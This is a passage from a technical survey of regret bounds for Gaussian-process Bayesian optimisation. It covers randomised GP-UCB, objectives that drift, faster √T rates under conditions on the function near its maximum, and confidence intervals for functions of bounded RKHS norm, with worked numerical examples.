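The draws have no upper limit, and over a long run a few are large. The largest of 1,000 is typically about 22. These rare draws prevent the failure that a constant β causes. Take two independent arms, so that the fixed part of ζ_t is zero, and suppose that arm 1 has a well-established value of 3 and arm 2 is untried. The algorithm tries arm 2 when ζ_t^(1/2) exceeds 3, which has probability e^(−4.5), or about once in 90 rounds. GP-UCB with β fixed at 2, the mean of ζ_t here, would never try it, and Thompson sampling would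 try it about once in 740 rounds.

### The key lemma

The proof rests on a comparison between the average maximum of f and the average of the largest upper bound. For any data D from the earlier rounds,

E[f(x*) given D] ≤ E[max over x of v_t(x), given D],

where the left side averages over f and the right side averages over ζ_t.

Start with an ordinary one-sided confidence bound for a single round. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than c standard deviations with probability at most ½e^(−c²/2). With β_δ = 2 log(|X|/(2δ)), this probability is at most δ/|X| at each point, so a union bound gives

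P(f(x) ≤ μ_{t−1}(x) + β_δ^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x) for all x, given D) ≥ 1 − δ.

Let M_δ be the largest of these upper bounds over x. Given D, M_δ is a fixed number, and f(x*) is at most M_δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so M_δ is at least the (1 − δ)-quantile of f(x*).

This holds for every δ between 0 and 1, so δ can be replaced with a random number U, uniform on that interval. The (1 − U)-quantile of f(x*) is then a random variable with exactly the distribution of f(x*), which is the standard recipe for simulating a variable from its quantiles. Averaging over U gives

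E[f(x*) given D] ≤ E[M_U].

The parameter behind M_U is

β_U = 2 log(|X|/2) − 2 log U,

and −2 log U is exponential with mean 2. So β_U has the same distribution as ζ_t, which proves the lemma.

Each draw thus corresponds to a confidence level. With 100 points, δ = 0.5 corresponds to a parameter of 9.2, δ = 0.05 to 13.8 and δ = 0.001 to 21.6. The algorithm in effect draws δ uniformly at random, so the user does not have to choose it.

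No constant parameter satisfies the same inequality. In the example with an established arm of value 3 and an untried arm, the average maximum is 3.0004, because the untried arm has a small chance of being better. With β = 4 the upper bounds are 3 and 2, so the larger one is 0.0004 below the average maximum. A larger constant would satisfy the inequality here, but it would fail if the established arm's value were high enough.

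### The bound on BCR

Add and subtract v_t(x_t) in the expected regret of round t:

E[r_t] = E[f(x*) − v_t(x_t)] + E[v_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

The first term is at most zero by the lemma, since x_t maximises v_t. In the second, the data and ζ_t determine x_t, so f(x_t) has mean μ_{t−1}(x_t) and the term equals E[ζ_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x_t)]. Summing over rounds works as for GP-UCB, with the constant mean E[ζ_t] in place of β_T, and gives

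BCR_T ≤ √(C T γ_T (2 log(|X|/2) + 2)).

Here C = 2/log(1 + σ⁻²), as before. GP-TS has the same bound. In the running example (100 points, 1,000 rounds, noise variance 0.25 and γ_T = 10), the bound is 349, compared with 661 for GP-UCB.

The proof needs a finite domain to keep the parameter constant. On a continuous domain, the grid argument makes the non-random part of ζ_t grow like 4d log t, and the regret bound has order √(Tγ_T log T). In two dimensions, with the domain size and both smoothness constants equal to 1, the mean of ζ_t in round 1,000 is 60.8. Avoiding this growth was an open problem as of the paper's July 2025 revision.

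### What the average over draws can hide

Takeno and colleagues object that comparing the BCR of the randomised version with that of GP-UCB can be unfair, because GP-UCB makes no draws to average over. Since the randomised version's BCR is averaged over its draws, a bound on it does not rule out an unlucky sequence of draws that might give high regret even after averaging over f and the noise.

They therefore bound conditional expected regret, which averages over f and the noise but keeps the sequence ζ_1, ζ_2, … fixed. This is the relevant quantity for someone who uses one random seed, and so the same sequence, on many objectives.

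The lemma averages over ζ_t, so it does not apply to a fixed draw. The proof inserts the average of v_t(x_t) over ζ_t, which leaves two terms to bound:

1. the difference between the average of v_t(x_t) over ζ_t and its value at the actual draw, both averaged over the data;
2. the confidence width ζ_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x_t).

The differences in the first term form a martingale difference sequence, because each ζ_t is a fresh draw and each difference has mean zero given the earlier draws. Azuma's inequality therefore bounds their sum. The corresponding step fails for single runs of GP-TS because the objective is drawn only once, but here f has already been averaged out.

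With L = log(π²T²/(3δ)) and s = 2 log(|X|/2), the result is that

E[R_T given ζ_1, ζ_2, …] ≤ 6√(TL) + √(Cγ_T (Ts + 2T + 2√(2TL) + 2L))

for all T at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draws. The formula in the paper has T in place of both appearances of 2T. This is a slip: the proof treats the sum of T exponential variables with mean 2 as a chi-square variable with T degrees of freedom, but it has 2T. The correction changes the constants and leaves the rate at √(Tγ_T log |X|) for large T, as for BCR. The mean of ζ_t stays constant.

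In the running example with δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 1,162, compared with about 7,000 from Markov's inequality. For GP-UCB, conditional expected regret equals BCR, so the comparable figure is 661, which is the better guarantee at 1,000 rounds. The corrected bound is larger because of its factor of 6. The standard exponential-moment bound for Lipschitz functions of normal variables replaces the 6 with √2, which lowers the corrected bound to 546.

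### Some fixed sequence does at least as well

The BCR of the randomised algorithm is the average, over the draws ζ_1, …, ζ_T, of the expected regret conditional on those draws. So at any horizon T, at least one fixed sequence of draws has expected regret no larger than this BCR. In the running example, some deterministic schedule has BCR at most 349.

The conditional bound extends this to all horizons. It holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of infinite sequences, so at least one fixed sequence has sublinear BCR. Such a sequence cannot be bounded, because the two-arm argument applies to any schedule that stays below a constant. But its average can stay near 9.8 for 100 points if large values are rare.

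This qualifies Takeno and colleagues' conclusion from the two-arm example that randomisation is necessary to avoid increasing the confidence parameter. The example rules out constant schedules, but not a deterministic schedule that is usually small and has occasional spikes. Randomness is a convenient way to produce the spikes without searching for a good schedule. The comparison depends on f coming from the assumed prior.

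### Bounds on single runs

Takeno and colleagues also want a bound on R_T itself that holds at all horizons and depends on δ only through log(1/δ). To get one they let the parameter grow again. Write ζ_t = 2 log(1/U_t), where U_t is a random number between 0 and 1. Given U_t, the two-sided interval at any one point fails with probability at most U_t, so over the draws it fails with probability at most E[U_t]. If

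E[U_t] = 6δ/(π²t²|X|),

the union bound over points and rounds adds up to δ, exactly as for GP-UCB, and

R_T ≤ 2√(Cγ_T (ζ_1 + … + ζ_T)) for all T

with probability at least 1 − δ over f, the noise and the draws. GP-UCB is the special case in which U_t is not random.

Randomisation does not lower the parameter's mean here, because −log is convex and so, by Jensen's inequality, the mean of 2 log(1/U_t) is at least 2 log(1/E[U_t]), which is GP-UCB's β_t. With the shifted exponential distribution, the paper's version adds an exponential variable with mean 2 to β_t. In the running example, this raises the mean draw in round 1,000 from 43.8 to 45.8 and the regret bound from 1,476 to 1,516.

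The table gives the four guarantees for randomised GP-UCB on the running example with δ = 0.05.

| Guarantee | Averaged over | Probability over | Mean of ζ_t | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCR | f, noise, draws | none | constant, 9.8 | 349 |
| Conditional expected regret, all T | f, noise | draws | constant, 9.8 | 1,162 |
| R_T by Markov's inequality, one T | nothing | f, noise, draws | constant, 9.8 | about 7,000 |
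| R_T by confidence intervals, all T | nothing | f, noise, draws | grows, 45.8 in round 1,000 | 1,516 |

Takeno and colleagues leave open whether a high-probability analysis can avoid the growing parameter, but their two-arm argument limits what it could achieve. With two arms, a draw exceeds 4 log T with probability 1/T², so with probability at least 1 − 1/T no draw in T rounds exceeds this value. The argument then applies with c = 2√(log T), and the arms' values need only be of order √(log T), so linear regret has probability at least a power of 1/T. As with GP-TS, this rules out a bound that depends logarithmically on 1/δ for every δ, but not a good bound at a fixed δ.

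### The experiments

The paper's experiments, which also appear in the journal version by Takeno and colleagues, measure simple regret, the gap between f(x*) and the best value among the visited points. They therefore do not estimate BCR, and wasteful trials do not increase the measured regret once an algorithm has found a good point.

In the synthetic test, the objectives were drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.1, on a grid of 1,000 points in three dimensions, with noise variance 10⁻⁴. Ten functions and ten initial data sets gave 100 runs of 200 rounds, and the plots show the mean and standard error over these runs. All the algorithms used their theoretical parameters, and the randomly drawn parameter in randomised GP-UCB had a mean of 14.4. GP-UCB, the Gamma version and Thompson sampling improved slowly, and the paper's explanation is that they explored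 too much. Randomised GP-UCB had the lowest average regret in most rounds, ahead of popular rules such as expected improvement. Because the 100 runs cover only ten functions, they estimate the average over the prior less precisely than runs on 100 separate functions would.

The remaining tests departed from the theory by refitting the kernel every five rounds and using heuristic parameters. GP-UCB used β_t = 0.2d log(2t), and the randomised version used a shift of d/2, which makes its mean parameter d/2 + 2. The tests covered three standard functions in two or four dimensions, with results averaged over ten runs with different initial data. On the two-dimensional Holder table function, the competitors' regret stalled between 0.1 and 1, while randomised GP-UCB's regret reached 0.001 within 60 rounds. Less exploration cannot explain this result, because the randomised version's mean parameter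 was 3, whereas GP-UCB's β_t was still only 2.1 in round 100. A possible explanation is that occasional large draws freed the algorithm from a local optimum.

Randomised GP-UCB had mixed results on three materials science data sets, each with 94 to 178 candidate materials. On the silver nanoparticle data, it found the best candidate within 42 rounds in every run, while expected improvement and two entropy-based rules needed at least 60. On the carbon nanotube data, expected improvement ended with lower regret than randomised GP-UCB.

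The experiments did not include GP-UCB with a constant β, so they cannot separate the benefit of a smaller β from the benefit of randomising it. They also do not show how much the results vary with the random draws alone.

### Objectives that drift

Mandl and Kekkonen study a problem in which a constant β is enough without any randomisation. The objective changes every round according to a model that Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher introduced in 2016:

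f_{t+1} = √(1−ε) · f_t + √ε · g_{t+1},

where each g_{t+1} is a fresh draw from the GP prior and ε, the drift rate, lies between 0 and 1. Every f_t has the same prior distribution, but the correlation between f_t and f_{t+n} is (1−ε)^(n/2). With ε = 0.01 it halves about every 138 rounds. The algorithm knows ε and discounts old readings accordingly.

Drift removes both causes of the two-arm trap. An unusually high value at arm 1 decays towards the prior mean, and an arm that GP-UCB has stopped sampling becomes uncertain again as its old readings become less relevant. The best point also keeps moving, so regret relative to the current maximum generally grows in proportion to T for any algorithm. The aim is to make the regret per round small when the drift is slow.

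The proof uses a separate confidence event for each round instead of one event for the whole run. Let q be the probability that a round's event fails. With a grid of τ points per axis,

β = 2 log(6/q) + 2d log τ

is enough, and it does not depend on t. As before, the range of f_t limits the regret on failed rounds. These rounds add a term proportional to T to the bound on expected regret:

E[R_T] ≤ √(C_1 T β γ̃_T) + T C_2 + T q C_3.

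Here C_1 = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²), γ̃_T is the maximum information gain under drift, C_2 is the rounding error of the grid and C_3 bounds the average range on failed rounds. The same steps work without drift, but in a static problem they would also leave a term proportional to T. That term would rule out a sublinear bound there, but it matters little here because the first term is already linear.

Mandl and Kekkonen then balance the three terms. For the squared exponential kernel, the average regret per round is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithms, once the horizon is long enough for drift to matter. The value of β that balances the terms grows like log(1/ε), because a reading stays useful for longer when the drift is slow, so it is worth exploring more.

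Their simulation ran for 10,000 rounds on a 20 × 20 grid on the unit square and averaged R_T/T over 100 runs for each setting. The best constant β was 2.1 at ε = 0.1, 4.3 at ε = 0.01 and 6.4 at ε = 0.001, an increase of about 2 for each tenfold reduction in drift. A broad range of constants around these values beat the growing schedule 0.8 log(4t). These averages estimate BCR per round and do not measure the risk of rare bad runs.

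### A confidence level chosen before or after the run

For single runs, Mandl and Kekkonen apply Markov's inequality only to the regret from failed rounds, whose average is at most TqC_3. With probability at least 1 − δ over the objectives and the noise,

R_T ≤ √(C_1 T β γ̃_T) + T C_2 + T q C_3/δ.

The last term grows like 1/δ if the user chooses δ after the run, because β and q are already fixed. A user who chooses δ before the run can make q smaller by a factor of δ, which cancels the 1/δ but adds 2 log(1/δ) to β.

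Suppose the domain is a list of 100 points whose function values are independent under the prior, each with variance 1, so log 100 replaces d log τ. The expected gap between the largest and smallest function values is then about 5. We start from q = 0.001.

| When the user chooses δ | δ | β | Increase in the main term | Failed rounds, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the run | 0.05 | 26.6 | none | 0.33 |
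| After the run | 0.0005 | 26.6 | none | 32.5 |
| Before the run | 0.05 | 32.6 | 11% | 0.018 |
| Before the run | 0.0005 | 41.8 | 25% | 0.021 |

The 32.5 is useless, because even the worst choice in every round loses only about 5 per round on average. Choosing δ = 0.0005 in advance increases the main term by a quarter and leaves the failure term almost unchanged.

Markov's inequality is probably too pessimistic for this problem. Over a long run the algorithm optimises many nearly independent objectives, so averaging over time partly replaces the averaging over the prior in a BCR bound. Mandl and Kekkonen prove a bound of this kind for the range alone, and it holds for any algorithm. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the regret per round exceeds the average range by at most 0.98 after 10,000 rounds and by at most 0.10 after a million. A comparable bound for GP-UCB's regret would remove most of the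 penalty for choosing δ late, but they list this as an open problem.

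## Faster rates proved with high probability but not on average

The regret bounds of order √(Tγ_T) for GP-UCB and GP-TS hold even if the algorithm keeps learning about the whole domain. For a Matérn kernel, γ_T grows like a power of T, so these bounds grow faster than √T. In practice, the trials soon gather near the maximum, where they provide little new information, and since 2018 several papers have used this to prove regret close to √T. Their proofs depend on the shape of the objective near its maximum. The resulting bounds hold for most functions drawn from the prior, with a constant that depends on the function, and nobody has turned them into a comparable bound on Bayesian cumulative regret (BCR) for the usual smooth kernels.

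### The objective near its maximum

A function drawn from the prior is also called a sample path. Iwazaki uses three properties of sample paths that hold for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2. For any δ_GP between 0 and 1 there are positive constants c_gap, c_sup, c_quad and ρ_quad such that, with probability at least 1 − δ_GP over the draw of f,

- f has a unique maximiser x*, and every other local maximum is lower by more than c_gap;
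- |f(x)| ≤ c_sup at every point;
- f(x) ≤ f(x*) − c_quad‖x − x*‖² at every point within distance ρ_quad of x*.

de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, had already exploited the shape of f near its maximum for trials without noise. There the regret falls almost exponentially with the number of trials, at a rate that depends on how f behaves near its global maximum.

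With noise the gain is smaller. Suppose the algorithm has ruled out every point whose value is more than η below the maximum. The curvature condition then puts the remaining points within √(η/c_quad) of x*, and on such a small region f is nearly a parabola, which a few numbers describe. Learning those numbers to accuracy η takes about σ²/η² trials, and each adds at most about η to the regret, so this stage adds about σ²/η. Halving η doubles this amount, so the total regret is of the same order as the last stage's. After T trials η is about σ/√T, and the total regret is about σ√T.

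### Scarlett's bounds in one dimension

Scarlett (2018), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension*, turned this idea into a theorem for objectives on the interval [0, 1]. The algorithm works in stages. It samples a set of points repeatedly, discards every point whose upper confidence bound is below the best lower confidence bound, and halves the target accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ_1 − δ_2 over the draw of f,

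E[R_T given f] ≤ C(1 + σ√(T log T)),

where the expectation covers only the noise. The constant C depends on the gap, the curvature and similar features of f, and δ_1 + δ_2 is the probability that f lacks the required features.

The theorem bounds fixed-function regret for most functions. Averaging over the noise is easy because the confidence intervals fail with probability at most 1/T. Since the conditions limit |f| to a constant c_0, the failed runs add at most 2c_0/(1 − δ_1 − δ_2) to the expected regret. Averaging over f is harder because the theorem gives no bound for the excluded functions. The algorithm uses the constants to decide which points to discard, so on an excluded function it may discard the maximiser and then incur a fixed amount of regret in every round.

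Flynn and colleagues cite Scarlett's paper as showing that Bayesian regret in one dimension is at least of order √T and at most of order √(T log T). The paper establishes the lower bound, but its upper bound does not establish the √(T log T) claim.

For the lower bound, Scarlett draws a function f_0 on a slightly longer interval and shifts it left or right by a small distance Δ, each with probability 1/2. The result has the same distribution as f because the kernel is stationary. An algorithm that knows f_0 must still find out which way it was shifted. If f_0 is the parabola −x² near its maximum, the two possible objectives are −(x + Δ)² and −(x − Δ)². Halfway between their maxima both equal −Δ², so a trial there has regret Δ² and gives no information about the direction. Trials further out are more informative but have higher regret if they are on the wrong side. With Δ of order (σ²/T)^(1/4),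 T trials near the maxima cannot reliably identify the direction, and the regret is of order TΔ² = σ√T. For σ = 0.5 and T = 1,000, this gives Δ ≈ 0.13 and a regret of about 16, before constants.

Regret is never negative, so a lower bound on regret for the favourable functions also gives a lower bound on BCR, up to a constant factor, but an upper bound for those functions does not by itself give an upper bound on BCR.

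The lower bound requires a reasonable chance that the maximum lies inside the interval. If f varies so slowly that its maximum is almost always at an endpoint, the algorithm has much less to learn. Flynn and colleagues mention an extreme case, analysed by Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, in which the objectives are linear in one dimension and Bayesian regret grows only like log T.

Scarlett's algorithm was designed for the proof. It needs the constants of the sample-path conditions as inputs, and Scarlett does not expect it to perform well in practice.

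### GP-UCB's trials gather near the maximum

Iwazaki obtained nearly the same rate for ordinary GP-UCB, which does not use these constants. The original proof uses γ_T even when the trials are close together and provide much less information. In a one-dimensional simulation with a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) and noise variance 3, Iwazaki found that GP-UCB's 200 trials concentrated around the maximiser. From about round 30, the information grew roughly as slowly as if every trial had been at the same point.

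The proof bootstraps from the old bound, which also holds for any subset of the rounds. When the confidence intervals hold, any n rounds have total regret at most

2√(Cβ_T n γ_n) + π²/6, with C = 2/log(1 + σ⁻²).

If each of those n rounds has regret above a fixed ε, their total regret is at least nε. Because γ_n grows more slowly than n, n is then at most a power of log T. Iwazaki sets ε to the smaller of c_gap and c_quad ρ_quad², so the points chosen in all other rounds lie in the region around x* where f is curved.

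The same argument shows how close to x* the remaining trials are. At most half of the rounds can have regret above twice the average that the bound allows. Applying the bound to that half shows that at most a quarter of the rounds exceed a somewhat higher threshold, and so on. The trials with regret below a threshold η lie in a ball of radius √(η/c_quad), so the proof can replace γ_T with the maximum information gain on that ball. For a Matérn kernel and a ball of radius ρ, this is at most of order

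ρ^(2νd/(2ν+d)) · T^(d/(2ν+d)),

up to logarithms, plus a term of order (log T)².

With ν = 5/2 and d = 1, the old bound on regret is of order T^(7/12), so the average regret per round is of order T^(−5/12), and the corresponding ball has radius of order T^(−5/24). The information gain on the whole domain is of order T^(24/144). Restricting to the shrinking ball multiplies this by T^(−25/144), which slightly more than cancels the growth and leaves only logarithmic factors. The regret exponent therefore falls from 7/12 ≈ 0.583 to 0.5.

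In general the growth cancels if 2ν + d ≤ ν², or equivalently ν ≥ 1 + √(1 + d). Iwazaki's theorem then gives

R_T = Õ(√T) with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_GP

over f and the noise. The user chooses δ, which sets β_t. The other failure probability, δ_GP, appears only in the analysis and covers functions with unfavourable shapes. When the smoothness condition fails, the method still improves the exponent, but not all the way to 0.5.

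For the squared exponential kernel, the bound improves from √(T(log T)^(d+2)) to √T log T. The power of log T in the leading term no longer depends on the dimension d, but the constant contains a factor of about 2^d, and the proof adds a term of order (log T)^(2d+4). For d = 1, ignoring constants, that term exceeds √T log T until T is about 10^15. Iwazaki therefore claims an improvement only in the dependence on T.

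### Any Matérn kernel with ν above 2

Iwazaki's argument shrinks the ball containing the trials using only the old regret bound. Trials in a smaller ball give less information, which improves the regret bound, and the improved bound places the trials in a still smaller ball. Takeno and Iwazaki repeat this step, and their proof replaces the condition 2ν + d ≤ ν² with ν > 2. Iwazaki had expected such a relaxation to need stronger conditions on the sample path, but it does not.

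They sort the rounds by regret, using thresholds of the form T^(−a). Up to logarithms the exponents are

a_1 = ν/(2(ν + d)),  a_(i+1) = a_1 + a_i · νd/(2(ν + d)).

Each threshold is as small as possible while keeping the total regret of the rounds between it and the previous threshold at Õ(√T). The process can stop once the exponent a_i reaches 1/ν, because the ball is then so small that its information gain grows only logarithmically. For ν = 5/2 and d = 2, 1/ν is 0.4 and the first two exponents are 0.278 and 0.432, so two thresholds are enough.

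The condition ν > 2 comes from this recursion. If the multiplier νd/(2(ν + d)) is below 1, the exponents approach ν/(2(ν + d) − νd), and this limit exceeds 1/ν exactly when (ν − 2)(ν + d) > 0, which means ν > 2. If the multiplier is 1 or more, the exponents grow without limit. The sample-path conditions also assume ν > 2, so the result doesn't cover the common choices ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2.

The table gives the exponent of T in the high-probability bound for GP-UCB. For the cases that fail Iwazaki's condition, the third column follows from the formula in that proof.

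| Matérn kernel | From √(Tγ_T) | Iwazaki | Takeno and Iwazaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 5/2, d = 1 | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ν = 5/2, d = 2 | 0.643 | 0.515 | 0.5 |
| ν = 5/2, d = 5 | 0.75 | 0.594 | 0.5 |

Takeno and Iwazaki also prove the rate for GP-TS, which is harder because the usual analysis relies on x* and x_t having the same distribution given the data, and this fails if the proof is restricted to functions with a favourable shape. They therefore classify each round by its regret and by whether x_t lies within a given distance of x*, and bound the average regret of each class over all functions. Markov's inequality then gives a bound for single runs, and the sample-path conditions ensure that the classes cover every round. The cumulative regret is Õ(√T) with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_GP over f, the noise and the algorithm's draws, with a constant that depends on 1/δ.

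### Why no bound on the average follows

A user can convert the original GP-UCB bound into a bound on average regret by setting δ to a small power of 1/T and adding the regret of the failed runs, because δ enters the bound only through a logarithm. The new bounds have a second failure probability, δ_GP, which affects the constants c_gap, c_sup, c_quad and ρ_quad. The conditions guarantee that these constants exist for every δ_GP. For example, the gap to the next local maximum is positive with probability 1, so it exceeds some positive number on 99% of functions and a smaller one on 99.9%. Iwazaki knows of no rigorous analysis of how fast the constants deteriorate as δ_GP shrinks, so the effect of a smaller δ_GP on the bounds is unknown.

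An artificial example shows how a rate can hold with high probability but not on average. Suppose the regret on each function is the smaller of C√T and the old bound T^(7/12), where C is a random constant of at least 1 that depends on the function. At any fixed confidence level, the regret is then at most a constant times √T, whatever the distribution of C, but the average regret depends on how often C is large.

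| P(C > c) for c ≥ 1 | 95% quantile of C | Mean of C | Exponent of T in the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/c² | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/c | 20 | infinite | 0.5, with an extra log T |
| 1/√c | 400 | infinite | 0.542 |
| 1/(1 + ln c) | 180 million | infinite | 0.583, less a log T |

In the last row, every quantile of C is finite and the high-probability rate is √T, yet the average has the same exponent as the old bound. The new rate may also improve on the old one only after very many rounds. Even with C = 20, C√T is smaller than T^(7/12) only after about 4 × 10^15 rounds.

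In bandits with independent Gaussian arms, an infinite mean of this kind does change how fast the regret averaged over problems grows. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues, 2023) studies an upper-confidence-bound algorithm whose regret on a fixed problem is of order (log T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next. With two arms and standard normal priors, the probability that Δ is below a small number x is about 0.56x, so 1/Δ has an infinite mean. The proof replaces every gap below 1/T with 1/T, which adds at most 1 to the total regret because such an arm loses less than 1/T per round. The average of the clipped 1/Δ then grows like log T, so the bound on Bayesian regret is of order (log T)². An asymptotic lower bound that Lai proved in 1987 has the same order, so the extra logarithm is not an artefact of the proof. The regret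 is therefore of order log T on any fixed share of problems below 100%, but of order (log T)² on average.

For smooth GP objectives, the expected cumulative regret may well be of order √T too. With ν = 5/2 and d = 1, the curvature constant enters the leading term of Iwazaki's bound only as c_quad^(−0.21), so halving it raises that term by about 16%. A small gap affects the rounds with regret above ε, which contribute regret of order ε^(−1.4), with no factor of √T. If small gaps are no more common than in the two-arm example, these rounds add only about T^(1/6) to the expected regret. This argument is not a proof, because small gaps, flat maxima and a small radius ρ_quad may occur together.

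For GP-TS, Takeno and Iwazaki's two upper bounds together imply a slightly better bound on BCR, which the paper does not state. The proof of the faster rate bounds the favourable functions' contribution to BCR by Õ(√T), with a constant that depends on δ_GP. The other functions have total probability at most δ_GP, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the bound on E[R_T²], they contribute at most of order √(δ_GP Tγ_T log T). This holds for every δ_GP, so for a Matérn kernel with ν > 2, BCR grows more slowly than √(Tγ_T log T). The size of the improvement depends on the unknown constants in the Õ(√T) bound.

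In 2026, Takeno and Iwazaki listed the extension to expected regret as an open problem, and later papers that year did not solve it. *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno, 2026) studies a method that picks the trial expected to reduce uncertainty most at the likely maximisers. The paper bounds the average gap between f(x*) and the value at the final recommended point, at a rate Takeno describes as comparable to most existing results. In August, Mandl and Kekkonen still used the maximum information gain to bound expected regret for drifting objectives.

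### Brownian motion: a case where the average works

Wang, Tan and Scarlett (2020), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Noisy Optimization of a Brownian Motion*, prove a bound close to √T on the full average for one non-smooth prior. Brownian motion on [0, 1] is a Gaussian process with kernel min(x, x′). Its paths have no derivative anywhere, so neither the curvature condition nor the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues for continuous domains applies. For this prior,

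BCR_T = O(√T log T),

and no algorithm can do better than order √(T/log T).

Their algorithm repeatedly halves the intervals that might contain the maximum and samples the endpoints and midpoints. At level h the grid spacing is 2^(−h), and the algorithm samples each remaining point about σ²2^(h+1) times. The total number of samples therefore depends on how many grid points have values close to the maximum. They use a lemma by Grill and colleagues, which shows that the expected number of grid points within η of the maximum is at most 6η²2^h. This bound equals 54 at every level when η = 3 · 2^(−h/2).

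A particular path may have far more near-optimal points than average, but the regret in each stage is proportional to their number, so the proof needs only the expected number. It does not need to bound the constants on the worst 1% of paths. The confidence bounds fail with probability at most 1/T, and the runs where they fail add little to the average regret.

They also ran the algorithm on 20 simulated paths, with ten noise sequences each, for horizons from 100,000 to 1.25 million. The average of R_T/√T appeared to stay bounded or grow very slowly. A similar bound on the expected number of near-optimal points might give an average-case result for smooth kernels, but one would also have to show that the regret of GP-UCB is proportional to that number.

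### The lower bound is a statement about averages

The √T lower bound has the opposite limitation, because Scarlett proved it for expected regret. Takeno and Iwazaki describe it as a bound on conditional expected regret, but the condition is on the objective's shape, not on the algorithm's random choices. A lower bound on average regret does not rule out a much smaller upper bound that holds for 95% of runs, since the other 5% could account for the average. For example, the two-arm strategy that never explores has average regret that grows linearly, while its 99% bound stays at 0.

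Scarlett's proof leaves this possibility open at one step. The algorithm could find the direction of the shift by sampling far from the maximum, where the two candidate functions differ more, so the proof considers two cases. If the expected regret is at least a constant times TΔ², the bound already holds, but that regret might come entirely from a few very bad runs. Otherwise the samples must on average be close to the maximum and provide little information, so the algorithm often guesses the wrong direction and has regret of order TΔ². Iwazaki considers the technique specific to expected regret, and Takeno and Iwazaki still list a rigorous high-probability lower bound as an open problem.

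A change to the proof, which neither paper contains, seems to give a partial answer. Any algorithm can be modified to switch permanently to the maximiser of f_0 once its trials have strayed too far from that point in total. The modified algorithm can never collect much information, so it has regret of order σ√T with probability close to 1/2. Whenever the original algorithm's regret is below this level, its trials have stayed close enough to the maximiser that the switch never happens, so the two algorithms behave identically. The original algorithm therefore also has regret of order σ√T with probability close to 1/2, given a favourable f_0.

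This would rule out a 95% upper bound growing more slowly than √T in one dimension, provided the favourable functions are common enough. Proving the stronger result that 95% of runs have regret of order √T would need a construction with many candidate functions, because with only two, an algorithm that guesses the direction is right half the time.

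## Objectives that are not drawn from the assumed prior

The bounds on Bayesian cumulative regret (BCR) discussed so far all assume that f is drawn from the algorithm's prior, which a user with one particular problem cannot check. Some theorists drop this assumption by fixing f and bounding the regret for every function in a class. Others keep f random but let its distribution differ from the assumed prior.

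### Functions of bounded norm

For a fixed f, the usual assumption is that its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most a known number B. The RKHS contains the weighted sums of the functions k(·, x_j), each centred on a point x_j, and the limits of such sums. On a finite list of points with an invertible covariance matrix K, the squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f. For the earlier points a and b, whose covariance is 0.8, a function with the value 1 at both points has norm 1.05. A function with the values 1 and −1 has norm 3.16, because its values differ at two points with a strong positive correlation. The assumption also implies that |f(x)| ≤ B whenever k(x, x) ≤ 1.

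Draws from a GP usually lie outside the RKHS of their own kernel. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, give the standard expansion of a function in the RKHS,

f(x) = Σ_m w_m √λ_m φ_m(x), with ‖f‖² = Σ_m w_m²,

where φ_m and λ_m are the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. A draw from the GP has the same form, with independent standard normal weights w_m. The first n squared weights add up to about n. If the kernel has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, as the squared exponential and Matérn kernels do on a continuous domain, the sum diverges and the draw has infinite norm with probability 1. With a linear kernel or a finite domain, draws do have finite norm, but no single B covers all of them. On 100 points the norm of a draw is typically about 10.

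Neither setting therefore contains the other. On a continuous domain, a worst-case theorem for the RKHS covers almost none of the functions drawn from the prior. Conversely, a theorem that holds for 99% of draws, or even with probability 1, may fail for every function in the RKHS. The two kinds of function also differ in smoothness. For a Matérn kernel, functions in the RKHS have roughly ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives, while draws from the corresponding GP have only about ν. Wang and Zhang (2023) use the RKHS figure in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*.

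### Confidence intervals without a prior

When f is fixed, the probability in a confidence guarantee comes only from the noise. The error of the posterior mean at x has two parts. The first, which would remain even if the readings had no noise, is at most Bσ_t(x). The second is a weighted sum of the noise terms. If the user fixes the trial points in advance, this sum is normal with standard deviation at most σ_t(x). An interval extending B + √(2 log(1/δ)) posterior standard deviations on each side of the posterior mean therefore contains f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ at any given x.

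GP-UCB chooses its points using earlier readings, so the weights depend on the noise and the sum is no longer normal. Srinivas and colleagues handled this with the confidence parameter

β_t = 2B² + 300γ_t log³(t/δ).

In the running example (100 points, 1,000 rounds, noise variance 0.25, γ_T = 10, δ = 0.05), this gives intervals of about 1,700 standard deviations. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the width in 2017 to about

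B + √(2γ_t + 2 log(1/δ))

posterior standard deviations when the model's noise variance is correct. Hu and Simchi-Levi state the result in a general form, which covers all points and all rounds at once. In the example the width is B + 5.1. For a function with norm 10, the size of a typical draw, the regret bound is then about 3,370, compared with 1,476 under the prior. The probability of 95% now covers only the noise, and the bound applies separately to every function with norm at most 10.

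Because the width contains √γ_T, the bound on cumulative regret grows like γ_T√T rather than √(Tγ_T). The extra factor of √γ_T is only logarithmic in T for the squared exponential kernel. For a Matérn kernel, it raises the exponent of T to (2ν + 3d)/(4ν + 2d), which is below 1 only if ν > d/2.

### Thompson sampling with inflated variance

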